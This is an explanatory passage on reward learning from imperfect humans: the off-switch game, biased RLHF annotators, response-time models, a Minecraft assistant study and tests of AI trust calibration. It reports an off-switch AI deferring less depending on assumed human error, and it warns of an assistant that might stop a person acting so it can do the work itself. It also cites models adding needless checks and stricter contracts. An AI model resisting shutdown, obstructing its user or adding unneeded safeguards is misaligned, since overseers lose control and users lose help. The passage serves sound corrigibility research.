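This advice is about learning rewards, and it has mixed effects on deference. In the running example of the off-switch game, raising the AI's estimate of the person's error rate from 10% to 30% cuts Δ from 2 to 0. But the effect can reverse if the AI's opinion of an action comes from the same person. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the AI starts out 40% confident that it is good. The person approves the action, and the AI considers asking again. Δ is 0.43 if the AI believes the person errs 10% of the time, independently each time, and 0.91 if it believes the error rate is 30%, because the first approval then leaves the AI less sure that the action is good.

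Fitting the noise level also helps with some biases that are not noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random, the learner's regret was 0.37 with the default noise level, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting did not help with people who were too optimistic. The noise level that best described an optimist could vary considerably between reward functions, so the level measured on known tasks was a poor guide to the level on others.

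The researchers also tested seven real people, compared with ten in Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's study. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. To infer each reward function, the learner estimated the person's noise from their feedback on the other four. The researchers gave people slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting the noise improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting the noise was particularly helpful when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request.

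The method depends on being able to "incept" a reward function into someone's head, as the researchers put it. An experimenter can tell a person that red squares are worth more than blue ones, but can't set how much a dieter wants cake.

### How reward models treat biased annotators

Developers of chat assistants usually don't know their annotators' true rewards. When they train a reward model on annotators' comparisons, most assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is noisy rationality with two options, and fix β at 1 for every person and every question. If 75% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will score the wrong answer about 1.1 higher. Adding annotators with the same bias makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

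*PEBS* (2026) points out that combining everyone's choices causes another problem, because the resulting reward model describes an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. If half the annotators choose A over B 88% of the time and the other half do so 12% of the time, the model scores A and B as equally good, though no annotator considers them equal.

Some newer methods estimate each annotator's reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes several that give each person their own β, but notes that a single number can't represent someone who is reliable in some contexts and unreliable in others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses a table of how often each annotator would answer "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true preference. Its method estimates these tables and the true preferences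 together, then gives more weight in training to the judgements estimated to be reliable.

Such a method has no access to the true preferences, so it has to rely largely on agreement between annotators. If nine out of ten prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the tenth will look unreliable. The votes would fit equally well if every true preference were reversed and every annotator were usually wrong. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair again, and ruling it out requires assuming that annotators are usually right.

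*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring consistency instead. Developers would check whether an annotator gives the same answer when asked again later, with a different framing, or with the options in a different order. This could identify people who have no settled preference, but it would miss people who consistently choose against their own preferences, such as the weak-willed dieter who chooses cake every time.

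A developer who wants to correct a bias that most annotators share needs another source of information about which answers are mistakes. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues use a language model as that source. Their questions come from research on cognitive biases. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and most say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a bias. When a choice is more likely to be biased, training treats it as noisier, and the reward model learns less from it.

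The researchers simulated annotators who gave the biased answer at different rates, and trained a small language model on the results. Before this training, the model correctly answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger of two test sets.

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct after training with fixed β (%) | Correct after training with adjusted β (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
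| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

With a fixed β and mostly biased annotators, the language model learned to give the biased answer almost every time. The adjustment prevented much of this, but only where the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

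For some biases, the judge's scores were informative but reversed. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and correct the scores. Without labelled examples, they could not have known which scores to reverse.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic, but reply that they do this only for biases that psychologists have long studied. That is a good defence for the question about Linda, which has a correct answer in probability theory, but a much weaker one for a dieter's choice of cake.

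Whether an annotator has made a mistake also depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence about a question with an independent answer, and those who have the authority to decide how the system should behave. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake if their role is to extend the designers' judgement, but there may be no mistake to correct if they have the authority to decide.

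Another approach is to influence people to state preferences the way the model assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to follow a chosen preference model, and also tried changing the question they asked people. Changing the question brought people's answers closer to the model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

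### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use response times as extra evidence about the reward. In their model, a person comparing two options accumulates evidence until the running total reaches a barrier at a or −a, and then decides. On average, the total moves towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value, but it also fluctuates at random. When a is 1, the model gives the following results.

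| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A learner that sees only choices would need a great many to distinguish a difference in reward of 3 from one of 4, but the decision times differ by about a quarter. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for reward functions that are weighted sums of features, the error of a standard choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses decision times, grows much more slowly. Their method also did better in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a system can't always adapt to new types of people from a few examples of their choices alone, but can if it also has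 their response times.

Response times can help to separate carelessness from weak preferences. Someone with a barrier of 1 and a difference in value of 1 chooses correctly 88% of the time. Someone with a barrier of 0.5 and a difference of 2 is correct just as often, so the two would look identical from their choices alone, but the second person decides four times as fast.

However, the model sets the size of the random fluctuations at 1. Doubling the fluctuations, the barrier and every value would leave all the choices and times the same, so the scale of the reward still rests on an assumption. Response times also can't show whether a strong pull is a mistake. A dieter who reaches for the cake immediately may love cake or may have very little self-control. Response times are also harder to use with written answers, because they include time spent reading.

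### An assistant trained with models of real people

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of human behaviour to train their Minecraft assistant. In their game, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to work out the goal from what the person does. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

The researchers recorded five people building in 18 sessions. The person built alone in half of the sessions and had help from an experienced player in the other half. The blueprint appeared on the person's screen as a transparent overlay, so the researchers knew the goal behind every move.

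They compared eight models of human behaviour. Two were reinforcement-learning agents trained to maximise the reward. One of these, trained with the PPO algorithm, was approximately noisily rational. Three models imitated the recorded people, and the other three used piKL, which plans ahead for reward but favours moves that people are likely to make. The table shows both reward-maximising models and the versions of the others that used all 18 sessions. Lower log loss means better predictions of what people did when they built alone.

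| Human model | Log loss | House finished after 10 minutes (%) | House finished after 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 80 | 95 |

The approximately noisily rational model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of about five in a million, compared with 14% for piKL. It also built much faster than people do. Imitation predicted moves slightly better than piKL but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Choosing a model by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have favoured imitation, even though it was noticeably worse than people at the task.

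Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. This is direct evidence that an unrealistic planner can make a trained assistant less helpful, though the comparison used simulated partners.

Sixteen new people then tried one of the piKL-trained assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the piKL-trained assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. The piKL-trained assistant learned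 from corrections, so when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others like them.

This was possible because the goals were known. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 had learned simulated planners from known rewards, and the Minecraft study shows that a similar approach can work with real people. But a misplaced block is clearly a mistake because the blueprint shows where it should go, and there is no such standard for deciding whether a dieter should eat cake.

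The study also doesn't test shutdown. The person can correct the assistant's work, and the assistant can treat each correction as evidence about the goal, but the person has no off switch. The researchers did warn of a related possible danger in one variant they tried, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

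*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to language models that can ask what the user wants. The assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user it meets. This makes the test more realistic, but it involves no real users, and the assistant's questions are about the task rather than shutdown.

### Whether anyone has measured deference

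As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied a trained system's assumptions about human rationality and measured how this changes its willingness to let people stop it. Researchers have calculated the effect in small games. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) solves the off-switch game for any given level of human rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac plot how far a person's move can shift a robot's beliefs as the robot assumes the person is more rational. Neither paper tests a trained network or a real person.

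In the nearest experiment, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which each model worked with an imperfect partner. At each of three stages, the model could take an action such as relying on the partner, checking their work, helping them or taking over. The researchers specified how the partner behaved and what everything cost, so they could calculate the best choice. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the others did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

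Several models responded to evidence in the right direction but from the wrong starting point. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and move to a stricter one after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the stricter contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 also paid for a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the cost. An AI in the off-switch game could make the same kind of error if it updated correctly on a person's mistakes but set the threshold for consulting them too high or too low.

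These models were given the person's reward function, and nobody could switch them off. A test of deference would have to hide the reward function and give the person a way to stop the AI. Laidlaw and colleagues' eight assistants would be a good place to start, because they were trained on the same task with different models of the human player. Adding a stop button that the assistants could obey or ignore would show how much those differences affect deference.
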